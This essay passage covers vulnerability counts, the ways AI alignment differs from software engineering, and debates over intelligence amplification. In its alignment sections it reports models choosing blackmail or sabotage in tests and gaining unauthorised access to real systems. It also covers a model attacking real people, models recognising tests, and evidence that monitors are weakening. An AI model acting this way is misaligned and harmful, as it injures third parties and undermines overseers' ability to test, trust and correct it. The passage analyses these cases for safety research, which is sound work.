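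Lawson doesn't think software has become more polished since AI coding began. He suspects that people tolerate as many bugs as they always did, and that managers want to use a tenfold gain in productivity to produce ten times as many features. This is only his impression, but it would make sense if customers notice new features more readily than the absence of bugs.

### How to tell when old code is running out of defects

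Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the existing code, but by mid-November there was little sign of this. Zero Day Clock recorded 57,883 new vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month. CVE.ICU's total in mid-November implies roughly 16,000 a month from September. The two sites may count slightly differently, but the pace had clearly risen.

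If the same amount of searching in unchanged code produced fewer and fewer serious flaws, that would be better evidence that defects were running out than a fall in the monthly total. A fall in the total would not be enough, because maintainers might have stopped reading reports or companies might have stopped paying for searches.

The overlap between separate searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second search found 40% of the flaws on the first list. If its 80 flaws are also 40% of all the flaws, there are 200 in total. The two searches together found 140, so about 60 remain. If the overlap were 70, the estimated total would be about 114, and only about four would remain.

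Anthropic reports that different searchers are finding the same vulnerabilities more often. In its ledger, the number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, although a change in record-keeping may explain part of this sudden increase. Taken at face value, more overlap suggests that fewer vulnerabilities remain.

But the calculation assumes that the searches are independent, and searches by AI models probably aren't. The models learn from much of the same material and may find the same flaws easy to detect, so two searches could overlap heavily even if thousands of harder flaws remained. A better test is to give the same unchanged code to a much stronger model, or to one that works differently. If it finds almost nothing serious, the code may have few serious flaws left. If it finds many new flaws, the earlier searches had exhausted only the flaws that those models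 could detect.

The six confirmed reports for curl were all of minor flaws, so curl might be an early example of a program with few serious flaws left. The search might equally have been too weak to find them. Repeating it with each new model would help to distinguish these explanations.

The age of newly found defects would also help show whether searchers are running out of old ones. Searchers can now find flaws that have been in programs for years. As fewer of these remain, more of the finds should come from recently written code. The number found each month would eventually settle near the number that developers add, as in the earlier calculation. Counts of known vulnerabilities would then show whether software written with AI contains fewer defects than the software it replaced.

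## How far AI alignment resembles software engineering

Software produces the AI models that write code, but nobody writes their behaviour line by line. A language model is a very large set of numbers that determine which word it is likely to produce next. A training program adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model predicts ordinary text well. Developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want by showing it examples of good answers, or by scoring its own answers and having the program make high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the second method reinforcement learning and the score a reward.

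The program that trains an AI model is ordinary software, so programmers' ability, reviews and tests matter as they do for other software. But a training program with no bugs can still produce a model that behaves badly if the developers used bad data or rewarded the wrong thing. A model can also learn something nobody intended from data and rewards that looked fine.

### A reversed sign and other defects

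A coding error once made an OpenAI model aim for the opposite of what its trainers wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the experiment. People read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the training program then adjusted the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text. Under this scheme, the ideal model produces each continuation with a probability proportional to:

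**original probability × e^(reward/β)**

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two continuations were equally likely to begin with, one has a reward of 1 and the other −1, and β is 0.5. The ideal model would produce the better one about 55 times as often as the worse one.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. In the example, the model would now favour the worse continuation by 55 to 1. Reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. The people rating its output had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

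The raters' accurate ratings made the model worse, but this was an ordinary programming mistake with standard remedies. A test checking that a cheerful sentence scores higher than a miserable one would probably have caught it. The paper suggests letting any rater stop the training, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop the line.

In the same project, the researchers trained models to summarise, and there the problem was the objective. The best-rated model mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers had wanted proper summaries, and they suspected that many raters were mainly checking for copying, which is quick and easy.

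It isn't clear that the copying was a defect. Copied sentences are usually true, and 55 of the 60 summaries the researchers checked were accurate, compared with 27 of 60 from a model trained on human summaries. Better programmers also could not have settled what the model was supposed to do, because the researchers themselves often disagreed about which summary was best. When two of them each chose the best of four, they agreed only about 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

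A small amount of bad training data in one subject can damage a model's judgment in others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a strong reward model on 1,000 harmful preferences from one subject area, and it began to score wrong answers above right ones in seven other areas too. By contrast, a wrong entry in an ordinary program's tax table affects only the calculations that use it.

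A program can learn the wrong behaviour even when the code, the data and the reward all look right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a program that learned to play a game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Its score would not have revealed this until somebody moved the coin.

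### Training errors in recent models

Laboratories have since reported several errors of their own. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

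The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' own output as training examples can reinforce such habits, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. No reviewer would have rejected an individual answer for mentioning a goblin, so the defect was visible only in totals across many answers. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to prevent the mentions.

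A more serious error concerned the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They generally try not to score it during training, because a model could learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally let its scoring system see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller error of the same kind.

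Redwood, an AI safety organisation, blames Anthropic's process and suggests that someone checking 100 random samples would probably have noticed the larger error, provided they knew what to look for. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. But the smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of including a faulty one. Redwood, speculating from outside the company, guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It adds that Anthropic wasn't relying much on the reasoning for its safety claims, so Anthropic may have been more careful elsewhere.

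OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found it by building a system to detect such errors automatically and running it on past training. Both companies employ some of the most sought-after engineers in the world. Their experience fits the evidence from ordinary software, where able people still make mistakes and a systematic search finds many of them.

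### Achiam and Byrnes on engineering practice

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has long argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of established engineering fields. On Twitter in 2021, he called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a proper specification. He imagined hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how the AI should behave and how much error was acceptable.

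Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He had spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim expertise in such work, but he saw what it depends on.

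The engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and what heat, vibration or sabotage it might face. They understood it well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, and they compared those calculations with detailed measurements from tests. Even if a device passed a test, a measurement that differed from the prediction could worry them, because it showed that they had left something out.

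Byrnes argues that AGI does not meet the first of these conditions. Engineers can specify that a sensor must report a quantity every so many milliseconds within a given margin of error. But suppose someone wants an AI to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, because nobody had thought of one yet. Such an AI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when its owners couldn't.

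One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, such as breaking the law. Byrnes replies that a capable AI held to the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If developers can get it to follow the spirit of the list, he thinks the list needs only one item, "Don't do bad things."

The point about loopholes is strong, but Byrnes probably underrates detail. People disagree about what counts as bad, as the OpenAI researchers did about summaries, and a long document can settle many such cases. Detail also seems to help in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of how its Claude models should behave and why. In a fictional test, the model then resorted to blackmail in 19% of cases, down from 65%. They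 didn't compare this with a one-line rule, and 19% is far above the failure rate an aircraft engineer would accept.

Practice has also moved somewhat towards Achiam's view. One commenter on Byrnes's post observed that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT already consists of writing a giant specification, which grows as the models become more capable. Byrnes expects this approach to stop working for AGI. The commenter agreed, but added that many people trust current trends more than abstract arguments about the future.

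Byrnes still calls the practices of high-reliability engineering "the bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation. His former colleagues couldn't test their sensor in the sun's atmosphere, but it worked there because they understood it so well. Byrnes thinks AGI will need the same depth of understanding, probably with a specification of the AI's motives instead of its individual actions. He says he doesn't know how to achieve this. He and Achiam agree on the standard AGI has to meet but disagree about whether writing hundreds of pages of specification would help to meet it.

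### Narrower goals and known hazards

Some commenters thought Byrnes had set the target too high. One suggested aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a single response from a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Such reliability would be worth having even if it didn't solve every problem that AI causes.

Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash in cold rain. In his view, an AGI's good behaviour has to carry over to conditions that nobody could test. Both points are sound, because narrow reliability is useful while people use AI for narrow tasks, but it provides little evidence about an AI that runs a company for years in a changing world.

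Another commenter proposed using the methods of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who reviewed the Shuttle software. In her hazard analysis method, STPA, engineers list the outcomes they can't accept, then the conditions under which each could happen, and design the system to stay out of those conditions. They don't have to describe everything the system should do. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, they would design the system to keep the device from being outdoors during a thunderstorm.

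Listing hazards could help prevent accidents like those of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The possibility that a model practising attacks can reach real systems is an obvious entry for a list of hazards. Preventing it requires a reliable barrier and a check that it works, but no theory of the model's motives.

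Leveson's method of hazard analysis is less helpful when the system, unlike a thunderstorm, can look for ways round a barrier. Analysts also have to think of the dangerous conditions in advance, and an AI that plans better than they do might find one they missed. The method is therefore most useful for models whose abilities people still understand fairly well.

Another suggestion was to treat a data centre full of AIs as a system built from unreliable parts. If 99.9% of the copies behave well, they could check the rest. Several versions of a program can vote in a similar way, but they tend to fail together. Copies of one model share this weakness because they have had exactly the same training, so a situation that misleads one will probably mislead many. Using models from different developers should help, though the developers may have made similar mistakes.

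### Whether people can specify, test and repair the system

Whether software methods carry over depends on how powerful the AI is. The table compares three cases.

| | Ordinary program | Current AI model | AI that can resist correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people specify what it should do? | Mostly, with some omissions | Partly, through principles and examples | Only in outline |
| Can they test it in realistic use? | Usually | Partly, because it may suspect a test | Not safely in the situations that matter most |
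| Can they repair it after a failure? | Usually | Usually, though the effects are hard to predict | Perhaps not |

Testing a model is harder than testing a program, partly because training can improve a test score without fixing the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues studied why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after they gave it several kinds of extra training, averaged over three tests. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

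| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results, but the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the similar dilemmas. Its rate of blackmail in the test fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to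 reduce it.

Programmers can make the same mistake by adding a special case to the code so that a failing test passes. A colleague can see the special case by reading the code, but nobody can yet read a model's numbers well enough to be sure whether it has learned a principle or only how to behave in one type of story.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measurement Anthropic made with tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

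cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without one, a good test result could mean that the model is safe or that it behaves well when it expects someone to be watching. An ordinary program behaves differently under test only if somebody writes code to make it do so, as Volkswagen's engineers did to cheat on emissions tests. A model can learn to do it without any such instruction.

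It is also dangerous for a model to mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a case in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. More realistic tests alone wouldn't solve this problem, because a model that has been through many realistic tests has some reason to think a real situation is another test.

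Even a perfectly honest test shows only how a system behaves under the conditions tested. In a 2013 discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepted that a thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next trial of the same kind. But he argued that using an AI in the real world after ten thousand simulations is not another trial of the same kind, especially if the AI has become far more capable or has changed its own code in the meantime.

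Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who disagreed with much of MIRI's approach, pointed out that the designers of Mars rovers could rely on a very restricted environment, because little in space can interfere with a machine. Luke Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied that making a superintelligent AI safe would therefore take much more work. Steinhardt agreed, but thought part of that work was to avoid relying entirely on formal proof. A proof about an AI's behaviour would need a description of the world the AI acts in, and that world is far more complicated than the surface of Mars.

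Current models most resemble software in that developers can repair them. OpenAI removed the reward for goblins, and Anthropic greatly reduced blackmail in its tests. A repair to a model can even do more than a repair to a program. Correcting the leap-year rule in a booking system doesn't fix other mistakes in its code, but teaching a model to advise other people about ethical dilemmas improved its own conduct in quite different situations. Training spreads good lessons for the same reason that it spread the goblins and the 1,000 harmful preferences, and developers can't yet predict reliably how far good or bad lessons will spread.

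People can only repair failures that they notice and survive. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth case, so the company later searched 481 million. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Software improves as people fix the defects that failures reveal, but if an AI's first serious failure allowed it to prevent any correction, people could not use what they learned to build a better version.

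### Training people to be right first time

In *Learning to get things right first time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed preparing people for this situation by having programmers practise writing code without testing it. A business could sell the training to software companies, or a sponsor could offer cash prizes and make it a team sport, leaving the contestants to discover which methods work. Cotton-Barratt chose programming because new problems are easy to invent and the answers are easy to check.

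He accepted that the methods might be too slow for commercial use. Perhaps people could halve their bugs only by working at a twentieth of their normal speed. That would ruin most companies, but it could be worth doing for a task that allows only one attempt.

Programmers can sometimes do this on a small scale, as Prechelt did with the telephone-number program, but he had a complete description of what it should do. Gram_Stone, a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post, objected that with AI, writing that description is the main difficulty. Formal verification could deal with ordinary bugs, but someone would still have to make the specification refer to what people really value.

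Another commenter, gjm, replied that the exercises were meant to teach a general habit of care, which might also help with specifying values. Evidence from programming suggests the habit may not transfer. Even on the same small tasks, programmers who were unusually fast weren't unusually accurate. An exercise closer to alignment would give contestants a customer's vague request and score them on how many of the customer's unstated needs they identified.

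A commenter called jacob_cannell thought the premise was probably wrong. The commenter argued that engineers who have to get something right first time build a simulation and practise in it, as they do for missile defence, and that AI developers could do the same with less capable systems. Cotton-Barratt answered that this was a good way of getting things right first time, so they barely disagreed. More recent evidence weakens the comparison, however, because AI systems, unlike missiles, may behave differently if they detect signs that they are in a simulation.

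The most sceptical commenter, bortels, who had worked in computer security, expected coding errors to make an AI crash or talk nonsense, not turn it against people. A reversed sign in OpenAI's code later did produce a fluent model with the wrong aim. But bortels also argued that the worst problems would come from the complexity of the whole system and that planning could not foresee them. Trying to prevent them through greater care, bortels argued, would be like trying to predict where lightning will strike. In bortels's view, developers should instead assume that the AI will go wrong and limit the damage, as lightning rods and firebreaks do.

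That is good advice while people can still contain an AI that misbehaves. For present systems, it can also reconcile *Learning to get things right first time* with its critics, since somebody has to build the lightning rods correctly too. For an AI that nobody could contain, bortels thought that even cutting the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 25% would gain little, and that it would be wiser not to build it. Cotton-Barratt replied that stopping might not be an option. If it isn't, halving the risk would be an enormous gain.

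## Whether abler researchers would make alignment more likely to succeed

Cotton-Barratt wanted to train people to get things right first time. A more radical proposal, human intelligence amplification, is to make people more intelligent. Its supporters discuss methods such as choosing or editing the genes of future children, editing adults' brain cells, and connecting brains to computers. No method can yet produce the large gains they want, but their reasons for trying are also reasons to put the most able people available today to work on alignment.

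### The case for more ability

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on amplification, set out those reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless its developers have solved alignment first. They therefore have only one attempt and must understand the problem in advance, whereas people who only want to make AI more powerful can learn from failures and try again. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra thinking power would help people working on alignment more than those working only on making AI more powerful.

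Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad outcomes do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to look after the patient afterwards. Nobody yet knows how to align an AGI or how to stop everyone else from building one. He attributes this to a shortage of ideas, which more intelligent people could supply.

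The surgery comparison convincingly shows that alignment needs a lot of knowledge, but it doesn't show that abler researchers would use their extra intelligence to acquire it. The argument that developers get only one attempt is also weaker for today's models, which they can usually repair after a failure, than for an AI that could stop them from correcting it.

Benson-Tilsen also gives a shorter argument that raising people's intelligence should reduce the risk from AI. Lowering it presumably would not, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. He admits that this isn't a proof. The claim about lowering intelligence is open to doubt, because less intelligent people might take longer to build AGI and so have more time to prepare, though they would also prepare more slowly.

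### Recognising a correct solution

Yudkowsky favours amplification largely because he thinks today's researchers can't tell whether they have solved alignment. He and Nate Soares explain this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alchemists sincerely but wrongly believed that they were close to making gold, and most scientists since then have needed experiments to correct them repeatedly. But Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone could check it against the clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice their own biases and get to the point where the plans they expected to work did work.

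Suppose researchers consider many proposals for aligning an AI and accept 90% of the correct ones. The table shows how likely an accepted proposal is to be correct.

| Proposals that are correct | Wrong proposals that researchers accept | Chance that an accepted proposal is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 1% | 4% | 19% |
| 5% | 4% | 54% |

Having five times as many good ideas helps about as much as accepting a fifth as many bad ones, and researchers who did both would do far better than those who did only one. But being stricter takes longer. The researchers in the second row would accept about one proposal in four, while the stricter ones in the third row would accept about one in 21. Good judgement is therefore most useful to researchers who have time to reject many proposals before accepting one.

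Tests and users reveal many of the defects in ordinary software, so an overconfident programmer can still end up with a good program. Researchers who had only one attempt at alignment would have to rely much more on their own judgement.

Supporters of amplification disagree about how much more intelligence people need. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, also by Benson-Tilsen, sets the goal of creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205 on the usual scale. He estimates that one person in a trillion would naturally reach that level, so probably nobody alive has. Any claim about what such people could do extrapolates even further beyond the evidence than the estimate of how rare a tenfold programmer is.

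### Security mindset

Yudkowsky has also argued that general intelligence isn't enough. In 2017 he published two dialogues between Coral, a computer security expert, and Amber, who keeps asking her for help. The first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, distinguishes two ways of thinking about security. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset, a term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, means looking for a positive reason a system can't fail, one that rests on as few assumptions as possible.

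Coral's example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that somebody will read the file, so he encrypts it, hides it and hides the key somewhere else. An attacker who finds a way to read the whole disk gets both the file and the key. Somebody with security mindset dislikes assuming that nobody can read the file, so they have the computer store only a scrambled version of each password, which is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they typed and compares the results. The system no longer depends on keeping the file secret, though Coral would still hide it as a second line of defence.

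Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI. Someone once told him that an AGI was unlikely to improve itself very quickly while its operators were away. He replied that, instead of guessing, developers should build the system to stop after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve it, so that it would be safe at any speed. This still assumes that the stopping mechanism works, but developers no longer have to assume how fast the system will improve, which nobody could check beforehand.

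The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about a company that wants to build drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, has made real advances in drone technology. When Amber worries that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone. Coral decides that Topaz can't build a secure system. She says that security mindset seems to be a separate talent from general intelligence and even from programming ability.

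Coral thinks an adviser couldn't make up for what Topaz lacks, because the adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient precaution. She recommends three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Topaz would also struggle to choose them, because people without the skill can't easily tell who has it, and he would probably hire somebody who talked impressively about risk.

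Security also takes time. For a new kind of system, Coral expects it to add at least two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less, compared with a careless project that has the same people and tools. A two-year project would take at least three years, and an eight-year project at least ten. She calls even this a very optimistic minimum. Better tools wouldn't remove the delay, because a careless competitor could use them to go even faster.

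If Coral is right, a laboratory could hire the most intelligent researchers and still fail because none of them had security mindset, or because those who had it couldn't overrule the others. The course data on programmers make the first possibility plausible, since speed barely predicted accuracy there. But Coral's own evidence is weak. She argues that the internet would be far more secure if intelligence and programming skill guaranteed security mindset. A commenter who had worked in fraud prevention replied that companies may be right to tolerate small losses, because stricter precautions would cost more than they saved. If so, insecure websites would reflect how much companies are willing to spend on security and would be little evidence of their programmers' ability.

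### Whether people can learn it

Several readers objected to the suggestion that people either have security mindset or don't. One defender of the dialogue conceded in a reply that Yudkowsky hadn't given much evidence that the skill is often untrainable. Yudkowsky doesn't quite claim that nobody can learn it. In the first dialogue, Coral compares it to programming, which some five-year-olds pick up at a glance and some adults struggle with. She adds that practice makes even the five-year-old much better.

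One commenter described how a medical equipment company learned to choose security experts. It made a loyal manager its head of security and sent him to training courses and hackers' conferences for several years. During that time he hired consultants, sometimes wasting money on them, until he could judge their work well enough to hire real experts. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests a way to solve the problem of choosing experts without being one. The same commenter said that the security staff at another large company left because they were tired of having no influence, which supports Coral's point about authority.

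Another reader, who had taken a university course in computer security, noted that exam scores had one peak instead of splitting into people who could do it and people who couldn't. This is some evidence against a sharp divide, though an exam probably measures knowledge of standard attacks and defences better than it measures whether students would question an unstated assumption.

A different objection is that good design can reduce how much rare skill a project needs. Coral insists that everything an attacker can reach must be robust. A critic pointed to Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments, so that its security depends mostly on the small part that keeps them apart. Another commenter agreed that Qubes was brilliant but said it worked because security experts had led the project from the start, with complete authority. Both seem right. A few exceptional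 people can choose a design that lets many others work safely, but somebody with authority has to choose it early.

### Rationality and strategic competence

Rationality and philosophical skill may be in short supply, as well as security mindset. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, doubted that alignment required a team with IQs above 200. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against people with an easier task. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. His evidence was mostly research showing that people can have high IQs without being very rational, along with his experience of very intelligent people who had bad ideas about AI. He noted that Yudkowsky and other colleagues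 disagreed with some of his views.

Benson-Tilsen's second post, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason he could think of why amplification might make things worse. He doesn't believe all of them, but he says some give him pause. One is that amplification would probably target whatever IQ tests measure, and so produce people who are more capable but no wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

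In a comment on that post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, argued that the idea has already been tested. By Dai's first estimate, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Ten years ago, they might not have been working to reduce the dangers of AI because they hadn't thought about them. Almost everyone has now heard of these dangers, Dai argued, yet almost none of the 11 million are trying to reduce them, and the mathematician Terence Tao is among those who are not. Dai concluded that strategic competence, the ability to work out which problems matter and what to do about them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Amplifying intelligence would then do little for the skill people most lack, and might create harder problems for them to manage.

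Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would still help people who have those traits a lot. People who lack them could compensate with intelligence, but only inefficiently, much as someone without natural empathy can work out what others feel by thinking hard.

Dai's observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't compare intelligent people with anyone else. Suppose 1,000 of the 11 million intelligent people work on the problem, and 2,000 of the other eight billion people do. Almost none of the intelligent people would be working on it, as Dai says, but they would be over 300 times as likely to do so as other people. Some of the intelligent people who don't work on it may have considered the danger and judged it small, or decided they could contribute more elsewhere.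 Only someone who already thinks the danger is large would count those decisions as incompetence.

Dai's argument is more convincing about the number of researchers. If very few intelligent people choose to work on alignment, making more people intelligent is an inefficient way to add to them. Persuading a few thousand of the 11 million intelligent people who already exist would be quicker.

### What a fivefold improvement is worth

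Even a large improvement can make almost no difference to a project that is very likely to fail. Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. She says that getting him to accept some good advice might make his odds five times as good, or 200,000 to 1 against, which would still round to a zero chance of success. For a project with a 15% chance of success, the same fivefold improvement would change the odds from 15:85 to 75:85, a 47% chance.

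| Chance of success before | After multiplying the odds by five | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |

Coral does not prove that improvements multiply the odds, but they do in the earlier example about judging proposals. If researchers accept a fifth as many wrong proposals, the odds that an accepted proposal is correct rise fivefold.

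People who agree about how much ability helps can still disagree about whether recruiting abler researchers is worthwhile. Someone who gives alignment a 30% chance of success should be very keen to recruit them, while someone who gives it one chance in a million should expect almost nothing from a modest improvement in ability and look for a completely different approach.

However, Coral's fivefold gain comes from giving advice to the wrong leader, and replacing the leader could help far more. Suppose a project has to get 20 difficult decisions right, and its leader has an even chance with each. The chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million, the same as Topaz's. A leader who was right 60% of the time would raise it only to one in 27,000, but one who was right 90% of the time would raise it to 12%, and one who was right 95% of the time to 36%. When every decision has to be right,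 ability that improves every decision can give a project that looks hopeless a substantial chance of success. This is the best reason for wanting people far beyond the present range of ability, though it assumes that their advantage would apply to all 20 decisions. If they lacked a skill that one decision needed, and had only a 1% chance of getting it right, their overall chance could not exceed 1%.

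Coral's starting figure is also questionable. One reader asked whether she could make a million predictions this confident and be wrong only once. The reader cited PayPal, which didn't realise at first that it would have to deal with fraud but succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. PayPal is a good counterexample for drones because it could lose money, learn from the loss and carry on, but it is a poor one for an AI that allows only one attempt. The general warning about overconfidence applies to both.

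When the difficulty of alignment is uncertain, most of the benefit comes from the more hopeful possibilities. If the starting chance of success is equally likely to be one in a million or 31%, multiplying the odds by five adds about 19 percentage points on average, almost all of it from the second case. It can therefore make sense to work mainly on plans that would help if alignment is only moderately hard. Amber goes further and suggests assuming that everything Coral says is false, since otherwise she can't win. Coral warns against making a habit of this. Someone who made five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, would be planning for a situation with about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being real.

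### How ability affects the race

Most people who could work on alignment could also work on capabilities, the research that makes AI more powerful. Suppose that, at the present rate, capabilities researchers would build AGI in 10 years and alignment researchers would need 30 years to make it safe. If everybody worked twice as fast, AGI would arrive in 5 years and the alignment solution in 15, which is still too late. Alignment would have to speed up more than three times as much as capabilities to finish first.

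Benson-Tilsen's second post gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments and quickly see what works. They can often combine a new training method with existing models and data, so one idea leads to others, and many people can work on different projects at once. Alignment researchers may be unable to study the most important problems until AGI exists. Their new ideas often rule out an approach instead of opening one up, and each newcomer has to understand what others have ruled out before contributing.

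Alignment may also depend more on traits only loosely related to IQ, such as patience, humility, security mindset and a willingness to drop interesting questions that don't help. These traits could become the bottleneck. Suppose raw problem-solving takes 90% of the time in capabilities research but only 50% in alignment, and amplified people do this part five times as fast. The 10 years until AGI would shrink to 2.8, while the 30 years for alignment would shrink only to 18. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows how greater intelligence could leave alignment further behind in relative terms.

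It would also leave less time for everything that intelligence doesn't speed up much. Benson-Tilsen points out that persuading the public, negotiating regulations and changing people's values mostly take legwork and time to think. If AGI arrived in 3 years instead of 10, governments would have 7 fewer years to respond.

However, abler researchers might choose differently. In his first post, Benson-Tilsen suggests that more intelligent leaders of AI companies would see more clearly that they were building something that could kill them, and would stop. If many obviously brilliant people agreed that AGI was too dangerous to build, others would find it harder to dismiss the warnings. He accepts that intelligent people can deceive themselves when their income depends on it, but thinks self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes easier to picture.

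In his second post, he responds that AI companies continue to attract talented people despite years of warnings. People growing up with amplified intelligence would face the same offers of money and status. They might also form a close group, miss one another's mistakes and become overconfident, and other people might trust them too much. Neither post gives evidence of how people with amplified intelligence would behave, so it is uncertain whether they would make alignment more or less likely to succeed.

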